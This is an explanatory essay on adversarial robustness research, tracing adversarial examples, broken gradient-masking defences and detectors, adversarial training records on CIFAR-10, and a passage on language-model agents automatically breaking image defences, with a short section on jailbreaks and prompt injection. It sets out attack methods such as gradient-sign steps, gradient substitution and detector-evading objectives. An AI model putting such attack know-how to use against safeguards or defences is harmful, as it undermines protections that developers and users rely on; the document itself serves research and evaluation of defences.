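# Adversarial robustness as a test of whether research investment can guarantee the behaviour of learned systems

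## What a guarantee means and what robustness research set out to do

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. The field grew quickly after researchers discovered that changing a photograph's pixels by amounts too small for the eye to notice can make a neural network mislabel an image it had labelled correctly, often with high confidence. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. By 2022 they had proposed hundreds of defences, and only a handful had held up, according to Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*.

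Adversarial robustness research matters outside computer vision because it is a long and well-documented attempt to make learned systems behave correctly on every input of some kind, including inputs that nobody tested. *Adversarial Robustness*, a tutorial at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, described the aim as systems that are truly reliable, whereas existing ones work "most of the time". Developers would like the same assurance about other behaviour, for instance that a language model is honest or that it never helps cause a catastrophe. The results in the simpler case of robustness give some indication of what similar effort might achieve there. Because "robust" has meant several different achievements, the definitions come first.

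### A classifier, its loss and its gradient

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a label. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is an input of 3,072 numbers. A neural network classifier combines these with its internal numbers, called weights, to produce a score for each category. The label is the category with the highest score.

A training program, rather than a person, sets the network's weights. It starts with random weights, runs the network on many labelled examples and measures each error with a single number, the loss. The loss is large when the network is confident in a wrong label and near zero when it is confident in the right one. The program then computes the gradient, a list of how fast the loss would change as each weight increased, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeating this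 many times produces a trained classifier.

An attacker can apply the same calculus to the input instead of the weights. With the weights held fixed, the gradient with respect to the input is a list of 3,072 rates, one for each colour value in the image. Moving the image along that gradient makes the network's answer worse.

Training usually aims for a low average loss. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that a model with a low average loss can still do arbitrarily badly on any particular input.

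### How two groups found the problem

Attacks on learned filters are older than the term "adversarial example". Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace them to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get a spam email past a linear filter, which adds up weighted evidence. Some hoped that nonlinear models would resist such attacks. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive attack worked on only 0.025% of the files. They attributed this to the detector's complicated internal transformation, which they thought was hard to invert.

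The attack turned out to be the weak part, because it suited linear detectors and nobody had designed it for nonlinear ones. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017 online copy, first published in 2013) used the gradient to guide the search instead. Šrndić and Laskov were among the co-authors. The search could only add elements to a PDF file, but five to ten additions were almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear detector. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade at first. The group found that a network's score was nearly flat over large regions, so the gradient gave the search no direction and it stalled after a few steps. When they added a term that pulled the search towards files resembling legitimate ones, it got past the networks more often.

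In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would switch its label. By Biggio and Roli's account, they wanted to see which features a network had learned, and they expected visible changes to the background or to the shape of the object. The changes they found were almost imperceptible, and they found them for every network and sample they tried. Heavy random noise left accuracy at 51%, while adversarial changes reduced it to 0%. The altered images often fooled networks with a different design or different training data as well.

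Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term "adversarial example" while helping to write that paper, explained the timing in his lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. He said that mistakes were the norm in machine learning until about 2013, so few people were interested in another way to cause them.

### Why many small changes add up

A linear classifier shows how an invisible change to an image can have a large effect. Its score is a weighted sum of the image's colour values, s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, and it labels the image "cat", say, when s is above zero. Suppose there are n = 3,072 colour values, each between 0 and 1, and the average size of a weight is 0.01. The attacker may change each colour value by at most ε = 8/255, or about 0.031.

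To push the score down as far as possible, the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. Each change then moves the score the same way, by ε times the size of its weight. The total shift is

ε × (average weight size) × n = (8/255) × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96.

Any cat picture with a score below 0.96 can therefore lose its label. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01 and each change is up or down with equal probability, the typical shift is about 0.017, some 55 times smaller. This is why a network can classify noisy pictures correctly and still fail when the changes are chosen deliberately.

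Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) put this argument forward in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and proposed that deep networks behave linearly enough for it to apply to them too. Researchers still dispute whether it is the right explanation, and theorists were publishing new results on the question in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). As a recipe for attacks, though, it worked at once. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input x, keeps only the sign of each entry, and takes one step:

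x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

For a two-way linear classifier, this is exactly the worst allowed change. With ε at a quarter of the brightness range, it raised a simple model's error rate at telling handwritten 3s and 7s apart from 1.6% to 99%. People can still read digits altered that much. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training on random noise barely helped. Two networks that Goodfellow and colleagues trained that way still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the attacked digits. Projected gradient descent, a stronger attack, repeats the step many times with smaller moves and pulls the image back inside the limit whenever it strays out.

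### Stating the property

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, what they know and what they are allowed to change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a defence without one is often either impossible or trivial to refute.

The attacker's goal may be any wrong label or one particular wrong label. An intruder facing a face-recognition system, for example, needs it to mistake them for somebody with access. The attacker's changes are usually limited by a perturbation budget, ε, under some measure of distance. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, describe the common measures: the number of pixels altered, the Euclidean distance between the two images, and the largest change to any single value, which the example above uses. The attacker's knowledge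 ranges from complete access to the weights ("white-box") to sending in queries and reading the answers ("black-box"). Carlini and colleagues adopted an old rule from cryptography, that the defender should assume the attacker knows how the defence works and keep secret only something easy to replace, like a key.

With these choices made, the property is short. A classifier f is robust at an input x with correct label y if

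for every x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ ε, f(x′) = y.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which this holds. Clean accuracy is the share the classifier gets right with no attacker present. Testing every allowed version of an image is infeasible even for a tiny picture. A budget of 8/255 lets each of the 3,072 colour values take up to 17 levels, which makes about 10 to the power 3,780 allowed versions. Researchers therefore run an attack and count the images that are still classified correctly. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack flips 40 of those, robust accuracy is at most 50%, and a better attack could lower that bound.

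Researchers deliberately simplify the problem by allowing only small changes to an image. Scoring an altered image automatically requires knowing its correct label, and an image close enough to a labelled one can be given the same label. Goodfellow called the resulting contest a toy game, useful for basic research because it is clear and hard, but irrelevant to most practical security. Real attackers have no reason to keep their changes small. Carlini and colleagues agreed that success in the toy game would not imply safety against realistic attackers, but thought that failure in it almost certainly implies failure against them too.

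In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained networks to keep the loss low under the worst allowed change to an input. They noted that if this worst-case loss is small, no allowed attack can succeed, and concluded that secure neural networks were "within reach". Their reasoning was sound, but they could only estimate the worst-case loss by running an attack, so the guarantee depended on that attack finding the worst change.

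### What effort can buy

Research on a defence can produce a proof, a lower measured failure rate, or an increase in the resources an attacker needs. These results are not equally valuable, and papers have often described one in language that suits another.

A proof covers every input in a stated set, and only a proof or something equally general justifies the word "guarantee". In robustness research, a guarantee is usually a certificate, meaning a demonstration, exact or with a stated probability of error, that no allowed change to a given input alters the output. However, Uesato and colleagues noted that certifying a model around a fixed collection of points does not certify the model as a whole. A certificate for changes up to ε also does not cover larger changes.

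A lower failure rate means that fewer of the tests someone ran ended in an error. This is useful when inputs arrive by chance, but random testing can still miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. An attacker also doesn't have to choose inputs at random. Goodfellow pointed out that someone who has found a single mistake can send it repeatedly, so a system that fails once in a billion times for ordinary users can fail every time for the attacker.

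Making attacks harder means that finding a working input takes more computing, more queries or more skill. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second, if the two are otherwise equal. Goodfellow considered the different question of which model is better for security, and between two with equally many errors he preferred the one whose mistakes are harder to find. Delay helps a defender who faces attackers with limited resources and can respond while they search. It helps much less if one success is enough to do the damage, or if the first person to find an attack can share it.

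A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists within the budget, because the search may have missed one. The security researcher Cormac Herley described the general problem in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016). Observation can show that a system is insecure, but Herley found no observation that could show an arbitrary system to be secure. Uesato and colleagues defined obscurity as the true worst-case loss minus the loss that a particular attack causes. This difference can be large. For one published defence, they measured 75% accuracy against the kind of attack used in its original evaluation, and below 10% against a search that did not rely on the gradient.

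Zimmermann and colleagues found a way to catch some weak attacks without building a stronger one. They kept a defended network's internal layers and replaced its last layer with a new one, which they trained to separate mildly altered copies of an image from copies at the edge of the budget. By construction, the new network has an adversarial example within the budget. They then ran the attack from the defence's published evaluation on this network. If the attack doesn't find an adversarial example there, its failure on the real defence is no evidence of robustness. The published evaluations of eleven of thirteen defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

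Failed attacks are still informative. Carlini and colleagues argued that if a powerful adversary who knows the system tries hard to break it and fails, this is strong evidence that the system won't fail through bad luck. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the adversary tried, so they asked for adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they target.

### The same question for language models

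Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as help with building weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets the forbidden output anyway. In a prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in material that a model reads for a user, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against the user's purpose. Developers would like to guarantee a property of the same form as before: for every input, the output stays outside some forbidden set.

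The image problem limits how much an attacker can change the picture because the right label depends on what the picture shows. If the attacker replaces a cat with a dog, the label should change. Dangerous instructions from a language model are dangerous whatever prompt produced them, so there is no obvious limit to set on the prompt, and researchers almost always let the attacker write anything. The set of forbidden outputs has no formal definition either, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in the position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. A developer can still measure a failure rate or make attacks harder, but a proof needs an exact statement of what to prove. The image problem had such a statement from the start, and Rando and colleagues describe even that problem as largely unsolved.

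## Image defences that hid the gradient or flagged the input

An attack that follows the gradient of a network's loss fails if the gradient is missing or points the wrong way. From about 2015, many researchers tried to protect image classifiers by hiding or distorting the gradient. Others left the classifier unchanged and added a detector meant to reject altered images. Designers of both kinds of defence reported excellent results, but nearly all of those results failed to hold up against attacks built for the particular defence.

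The effect of removing a usable gradient is called gradient masking. A network with a masked gradient still has adversarial examples within the perturbation budget, but the usual gradient-based search no longer finds them, so a test that relies on that search overstates the network's robust accuracy, sometimes by a large margin.

### Defensive distillation

A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns the scores z₁, …, zₙ for its n categories into probabilities:

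pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(zₙ/T)).

The number T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the categories. Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and colleagues used this in a defence they named defensive distillation. They trained a network at a high temperature (100 worked best) and recorded the probabilities it gave for each training image. Then they trained a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities, again at the high temperature, and set its temperature back to 1 before using it. They hoped that labels such as "80% a seven, 20% a one" would stop the second network from fitting the training images too closely and so remove its blind spots.

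On handwritten digits, the success rate of their test attack fell from 91% at temperature 1 to 24% at temperature 5 and 0.5% at temperature 100. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped the single-step gradient attack. The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that a slightly modified standard attack could make the defended network output a chosen label on 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

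A month later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) provided an explanation and a better attack. During training the softmax divides every score by 100, so the network learns to produce scores about 100 times larger. At temperature 1 the softmax no longer shrinks them. If the top score on an ordinary network leads the next one by 5, the runner-up's probability is about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. If the lead grows to 500, that probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient rounds to zero too, so an attack that follows it has no direction to move in and stays where it started.

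Carlini and Wagner got round this by running their search on the scores before the softmax, and it succeeded on every image. Distillation moved the nearest adversarial examples slightly further away. On small colour photographs, the average Euclidean distance to one rose from 0.33 to 0.60, but a distance of 0.60 still amounts to changing each colour value by only about 1% of the brightness range.

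### Recovering a blocked gradient

Distillation masked the gradient through a rounding error that its designers had not planned. Later defences often included some step that was bound to disrupt the gradient. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine of the defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. All nine came with claims, though not proofs, of robustness against an attacker with full access to the network. As *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports, seven of them relied on masked gradients. The three researchers broke six completely and one partly, while keeping to the threat model that each defence's designers had chosen. Four of the seven show the range of designs:

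| Defence | What blocked the gradient | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | A step function | 50% | 0% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the image | Non-differentiable and random steps | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | A very long computation | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones followed by zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the colour usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips one entry, so the derivative is zero or undefined everywhere. To get past this, the attackers used the defence unchanged to compute its output, but replaced each step with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient.

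A similar substitution works on defences that first clean the image with some process g and then pass it to a classifier f. The cleaned image has to stay close to the original, or the classifier would fail on ordinary photographs. So g(x) ≈ x, the derivative of g is roughly 1, and the attacker can use the approximation

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the point g(x).

Each step of the search is then slightly off. With enough steps it still arrives at an adversarial example.

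Randomness calls for a different remedy. If a defence applies a random transformation t to every image, the gradient for one draw of t may be useless for the next. The attacker therefore aims at the average output over many draws:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ the mean of ∇ₓ f(t(x)) over k draws.

An attack using ten random draws per step reduced accuracy to 0% for a defence that randomly switched off parts of the network. Another defence, random resizing and padding, enlarged each image by up to a tenth and put it at a random position on a blank background, which allows about 12,500 combinations. Its designers had tried an attack prepared for a small fixed set of these combinations and had dismissed a search over more of them as "computationally impossible". Athalye, Carlini and Wagner sampled new combinations throughout the search, and the altered images fooled the classifier ten times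 out of ten. A random defence has to label ordinary images correctly on nearly every draw, so its draws have a great deal in common, and an attacker can target what they share.

PixelDefend used a generative model, a network that estimates how probable an image is, to move each input to a more probable image nearby. This takes so many successive computations that the gradient nearly vanishes passing back through them. Attackers again succeeded by calculating the gradient as if the whole process left the image unchanged. Defense-GAN, a similar design tested on handwritten digits, was the only one of these defences that broke only partly, with the attack working on 45% of images. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would have left some altered digits unchanged, but the real version searched imprecisely for the nearest suitable image, which spoiled some of the attacks.

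Some of the designers' own results contained warning signs. An attacker with full access can do anything an outsider can, so the outsider should never do better. But when the designers of thermometer encoding combined it with adversarial training, their network kept 80% accuracy against their full-access attack and only 67% against adversarial images made using a different network. Other signs of gradient masking are a single gradient step that beats many small ones, random guessing that finds adversarial examples where the gradient search found none, and an attack that still fails on some images when it can change them without limit. Such an attack could replace the whole picture, so any failure must come from a flaw in the attack.

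The better attack cut that 80% to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% at the same budget, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust. The network had trained against attacks that the encoding had already weakened, and never learned to resist stronger ones. The two ICLR defences whose claims held up were also based on adversarial training.

### Detectors

A detector only has to flag an altered image, which sounds easier than labelling it correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. Some were neural networks trained to tell altered images from ordinary ones. Others used statistics of the pixels or of the classifier's internal activity, or measured how much the classifier's answer varied when parts of the classifier were randomly switched off.

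Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who did not know a detector was present. One used the classifier's inner layers and caught 99% of images from simple attacks. Against a stronger attack it caught 81%, but also rejected 28% of ordinary photographs. Another compared how strongly images varied along different statistical directions, and it separated altered handwritten digits from ordinary ones well. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the way the digit images were laid out. Each digit sits in the middle of a black square, so the border pixels of an ordinary image are almost always exactly zero, and the attacks had changed them slightly. They could find no such difference in colour photographs, and an attacker altering digits might leave the border unchanged.

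An attacker who knows about the detector can include it in the search. Carlini and Wagner looked for an image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ(x′) + ℓ_D(x′)),

where ℓ is low when the classifier gives the label the attacker wants, ℓ_D is low when the detector accepts the image, and c sets the balance between a successful attack and a small change. If the detector is a neural network, it has a gradient just as the classifier does, so following both at once is little harder than following one. Detectors of this kind turned out to be the least effective of all. One design gave the classifier an extra category for altered images, and on digits it caught 98.5% of attacks by somebody unaware of it. Once Carlini and Wagner attacked the network with the extra category included, they succeeded every time, and the average change they needed grew by only 10%.

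The detector that relied on switching off parts of the network at random did best, and was the only one Carlini and Wagner considered "not completely broken". Their first adaptive attack failed because its objective varied over too wide a range for the search to make progress, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. Had they stopped there, they could have reported a successful defence supported by an adaptive test. They then changed the objective to try to fool many randomly thinned copies of the network together, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. On photographs, it needed changes about five times larger than without the detector, but these were still imperceptible.

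Against an attacker with full knowledge, five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little and two helped only on simple images. Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial examples from ordinary images.

### Why a robust detector implies a robust classifier

Breaking ten detectors doesn't show that an eleventh will fail. But in 2021 the computer scientist Florian Tramèr proved that detection is not fundamentally easier than classification, because anyone with a detector that is robust to perturbations of size ε can use it to build a classifier that is robust to perturbations of size ε/2.

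A classifier with a detector attached is robust at an ordinary image x with correct label y if it accepts x and labels it y, and if it either rejects or labels as y every image within distance ε of x. We can use it to build a new classifier. Given an image z, the new classifier searches all the images within ε/2 of z, picks any one that the detector accepts, and returns the label the original classifier gives it.

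Suppose an attacker has produced z by changing x by at most ε/2. The search is certain to find something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts it. It may settle on some other accepted image u instead. But the distance from u to x is at most the distance from u to z plus the distance from z to x, so

distance(u, x) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

By the second condition, any accepted image that close to x has the label y, so the new classifier labels z correctly whichever image it picks.

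This classifier would be too slow to run in practice. For a detector robust at 8/255 on images of 3,072 colour values, the classifier has to search all changes of up to 4/255, which allows up to nine levels for each value and about 10 to the power 2,931 images in total. But the construction needs no extra training data, and it works image by image, so the detector's success rate carries over to the classifier. If a detector really handles 90% of test images at 8/255, then a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists.

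Readers can use the proof to check a claimed breakthrough in detection by halving the perturbation budget and comparing the result with the best robust classifiers. If the detector is well ahead of them, either a much more robust classifier exists or the detector was tested against a weak attack. Tramèr applied this check to published detectors and found that most implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. Given how earlier detectors had fared, weak attacks are the more likely explanation.

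The check can't prove that a detector is broken, because robust classification might need an enormous amount of computation while robust detection needs little, in which case a strong detector could be genuine. But if robust classification is impossible in principle, so is robust detection. The argument also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, rejecting every image that has two different labels within ε/2 of it produces a detector that is robust at ε, though this also requires an impractical search.

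### Why adaptive tests missed the flaws

Researchers responded to the early breaks by testing their defences more seriously. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that almost no defences published in 2017 were tested against an adaptive attack in their original papers, compared with about a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, chosen to cover a wide range of ideas, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most added no robustness over the baseline model. Every design team that replied accepted that the attacks worked.

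The breaks used only techniques already published by other researchers, so a lack of tools can't explain why the designers' own tests missed the flaws. Many teams had reused an "adaptive" attack from an earlier paper without adapting it to their own defence, which made the test closer to a static evaluation. Many had also chosen the wrong quantity for their attack to maximise. In several papers that quantity could be high while the label stayed correct, in which case even a perfect search would have failed. The attacks that worked were consistently simpler than those in the original papers, and as close as possible to plain gradient descent on a well-chosen loss.

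One of the thirteen defences, published in 2020, masked the gradient on purpose. It kept only the largest outputs in each layer and set the rest to zero, so a slight change to the image altered which outputs were kept and made the predictions jump. Where gradients were of little use, Tramèr and colleagues sometimes did better with a search that used only the network's output scores. Against several detectors, they altered the input until its values in an inner layer matched those of an ordinary image from a different category, so that a detector looking for unusual internal activity would find none.

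The people who design a new defence usually test it themselves, and they hope the attack fails. They have little reason to try again after a first failure, though the detector with random switching shows how much a second attempt can matter. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needed an attack adjusted to it.

### AutoAttack and what it fixed

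Even so, part of the testing could be standardised. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence with no settings for the user to choose. Two follow the gradient in many small steps and adjust the step size automatically. One of these uses the ordinary training loss, and the other uses a ratio of differences between scores, which stays the same if all the scores grow a hundredfold. That ratio would therefore have avoided the rounding problem that protected distilled networks. The third attack looks for the smallest change that switches the label, and the fourth tries random square patches without using the gradient. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

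Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. According to Talluri's summary in *AUTO-ART* (2026), it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack meant that designers no longer chose and tuned the attack on their own defences, and it made results comparable. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, adopted it as the standard test. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models there for one setting, small colour photographs with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

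AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks that designers know in advance, so surviving it is necessary but doesn't prove that a defence is robust. Talluri describes a later attack that was more effective than AutoAttack against 16 of 20 defended models. He also reports that TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, masks gradients under some settings.

The most prominent recent failure, diffusion-based purification, followed the pattern of 2018. This defence adds noise to an image and has a generative model remove it before classification, in the hope that the attacker's changes will disappear with the noise. It combines two of the old obstacles, randomness and a very long computation. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that earlier tests had computed the gradient incorrectly and sampled too few random draws. When they corrected both errors, the defence collapsed,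 even in versions that took a majority vote over several runs. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026), in its review of the field, still describes a persistent cycle in which adaptive attacks break new defences.

Researchers are also still trying to hide the gradient. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (October 2026) proposes altering a classifier's output scores to mislead attackers who can only submit images and read the scores that come back. Hiding the gradient makes more sense against these attackers, because they never had it and must estimate it from many queries. Spoiling the estimate can make the attack harder. The defence offers much less protection against someone who builds adversarial examples on a substitute network and transfers them, as Carlini and Wagner did to the detectors.

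### AI agents as attackers

Computers had always carried out the search for an adversarial example. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which mainly describes how twelve language-model defences were broken, notes that on images, simple algorithms that needed little computation did this far better than any human could. People still had to read a defence's code, work out what blocked the gradient and set up a search that got round it. Tramèr and colleagues thought nobody could automate this work.

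Carlini and Tramèr later helped to build *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether language models could break such defences. The team started with more than 600,000 papers and narrowed them down to 211 that proposed sufficiently different defences and came with code. They could get only 46 of these to run, which gave them 51 working implementations. They added 24 defences from a self-study course that rewrite published ideas as short, clean programs. An AI agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within the budget. It breaks a defence if accuracy on the altered images falls below half of the accuracy on the originals.

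In the first results, from March 2025, the best agent on real research code, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defences. It got 31 running in a usable form and found a way to compute gradients for 22. A single gradient step worked on 13, and repeated steps worked on 11. When a defence had masked the gradient and the search made no progress, the agent never identified the fix. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the models kept calling functions that version did not have. The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

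The agents improved within months. In the conference version of July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences. Several agents together broke 37% of them and 87% of the course exercises. These figures are for models from mid-2025 and are best read as a minimum for later ones. Not every success refutes a published paper, because the benchmark may run a defence in a simplified form or with poor settings.

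The gap between 87% and 37% suggests that much of the agents' difficulty came from old, disorderly research code. The course exercises use the same kinds of defence in short, clean code, and the agents could break most of them.

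## Adversarial training: what it gained and what it cost

In adversarial training, the training program attacks the network at every step and then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the attacked images correctly. Adaptive attacks that cut the accuracy of many other image defences to almost zero have taken only a few percentage points off the main results of adversarial training. Researchers have tested it on the same photographs at the same perturbation budget since 2017, so its record shows fairly clearly what sustained effort achieved.

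### Training against the worst change

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small:

min over θ of E[L(θ, x, y)],

where E stands for the average over images x with correct labels y. Adversarial training replaces each image's loss with its loss under the worst allowed change δ:

min over θ of E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε.

Mądry and colleagues took this form from robust optimisation, a field they trace to the statistician Abraham Wald. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is the trainer's.

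For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact solution. The worst allowed change lowers the score of the cat classifier described earlier by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), or about 0.96, so a cat picture with score s counts in training as if its score were s − 0.96. Training can increase this reduced score by raising s or shrinking the total size of the weights. It therefore tends to drop the thousands of weak clues whose small errors an attacker can add together.

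A deep network has no such formula, so the program has to search for a bad change. It takes a batch of images and moves each one to a random point within the budget. Then it runs projected gradient descent, repeating the update

x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇ₓL)),

where α is the step size and Π pulls any colour value that has left the allowed range back to its edge. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. Suppose a colour value is 120 on the scale from 0 to 255 and the random start moves it to 125. If the gradient is positive, the first step takes it to 127. The second would take it to 129, and Π returns it to 128, the highest value allowed.

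After the attack, the program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the attacked images and their original labels, and updates the weights. It then discards the attacked images. When the same photograph comes up again, the program runs a new attack on it with the updated weights.

The worst change to an image depends on the network's weights, so updating them against the current worst change may not lower the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that the method works for smooth functions. After a small update, the worst change either stays where it was, at the edge of the budget, or shifts slightly near a peak of the loss, where small shifts hardly affect the loss, so the trainer can treat it as fixed for one update. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real networks, because they aren't smooth everywhere and the seven-step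 attack only approximates the worst change. Still, Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images fell consistently during training.

### Why it held up against adaptive attacks

Adversarial training repeats the search for adversarial examples after every update to the network's weights, so the network trains on its current errors. A simpler defence would be to collect a large set of adversarial examples once and add them to the training data. The network would learn to label that set correctly, but training changes its weights, and an attacker can use the new weights to find examples that were not in the set.

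The search also has to be strong. Mądry and colleagues trained some networks against fresh attacks that took only one large step. These attacks produced such a narrow range of changes that the networks learned to recognise them. The networks did poorly on unaltered images and, at large budgets, had no robustness to attacks with several steps.

An attack with several steps might have a similar blind spot, so the team looked for one. They ran their attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than theirs, and that a network trained against theirs would therefore resist the others too. They acknowledged that the search might have missed isolated points with much higher loss.

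Their main test used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. With a budget of 8/255, their best network kept 45.8% accuracy against a 20-step attack, a result they called "far from satisfactory". In late 2020, the public ranking on RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* listed their method at 44.04% under AutoAttack. Four other published defences on the same list scored below 2%, and an ordinary network scored 0%. The method lost so little accuracy because it never obstructed attackers' use of the network's gradient, which the designers had themselves used to attack the network thousands of times.

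Resisting attacks also takes a larger network than classifying ordinary images. When Mądry and colleagues trained their smallest networks against the strong attack, the networks gave every image the same label, although the same designs could learn to classify unaltered images well. Larger networks improved the CIFAR-10 result, as the team expected.

### The CIFAR-10 record

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised the record to 73.71%, from about 71% the year before. The highest figure in *VanillaBench*, a July 2026 survey of defended models, is 75.28%. Combined with RobustBench's earlier list, these sources give the following history for a budget of 8/255:

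| Year | Main change | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Training against attacks with several steps | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES, which balances clean and robust accuracy | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 59.53% |
| 2020 | A much larger network, with extra photographs | 65.87% |
| 2023 | Artificial images from better generative models | 70.69% |
| 2023 | A revised network design | 71.07% |
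| 2024 | A larger network and 500 million training images | 73.71% |
| 2024 | A filter added to a trained network | 75.28% |

Most of these gains came from more data and larger networks trained in much the same way. For the last one, Amini and colleagues instead took a trained network of the same design as Bartoldson and colleagues' and added a filter that removes small variations in its internal values.

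The best ordinary classifiers label 99.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. After seven years of work on defences, the best defended classifier still mislabelled about a quarter of the test photographs when an attacker could alter them only in ways that are hard to see.

No higher figure published since appears to have withstood adaptive attacks. The newest model in *VanillaBench* dates from 2024, and later papers have often compared training methods on much smaller networks. *Robust Alignment* (2026), for example, compares its method with earlier ones that reach about 50% on CIFAR-10. A higher score on the standard test wouldn't be enough to show that a model was more robust. Boytsov (2025), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, describes a randomised group of networks that scored 90.8% under AutoAttack and 18.2% under an attack designed for those networks.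 The paper's main purpose was to expose weaknesses in AutoAttack. The maintainers of the ranking guard against such cases by inviting outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, as their paper *RobustBench* (2021) explains.

Even the accepted figures are probably somewhat too high. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) presents an attack that was tried on leading robust models for two harder image datasets and fooled each of them on more images than AutoAttack did.

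### What more scale would buy

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know why CIFAR-10 robustness was still unsolved, and whether the answer was simply a lack of scale. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they produced the others with generative models of varying quality. After more than 200 training runs, they fitted a formula for the loss on test images:

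L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

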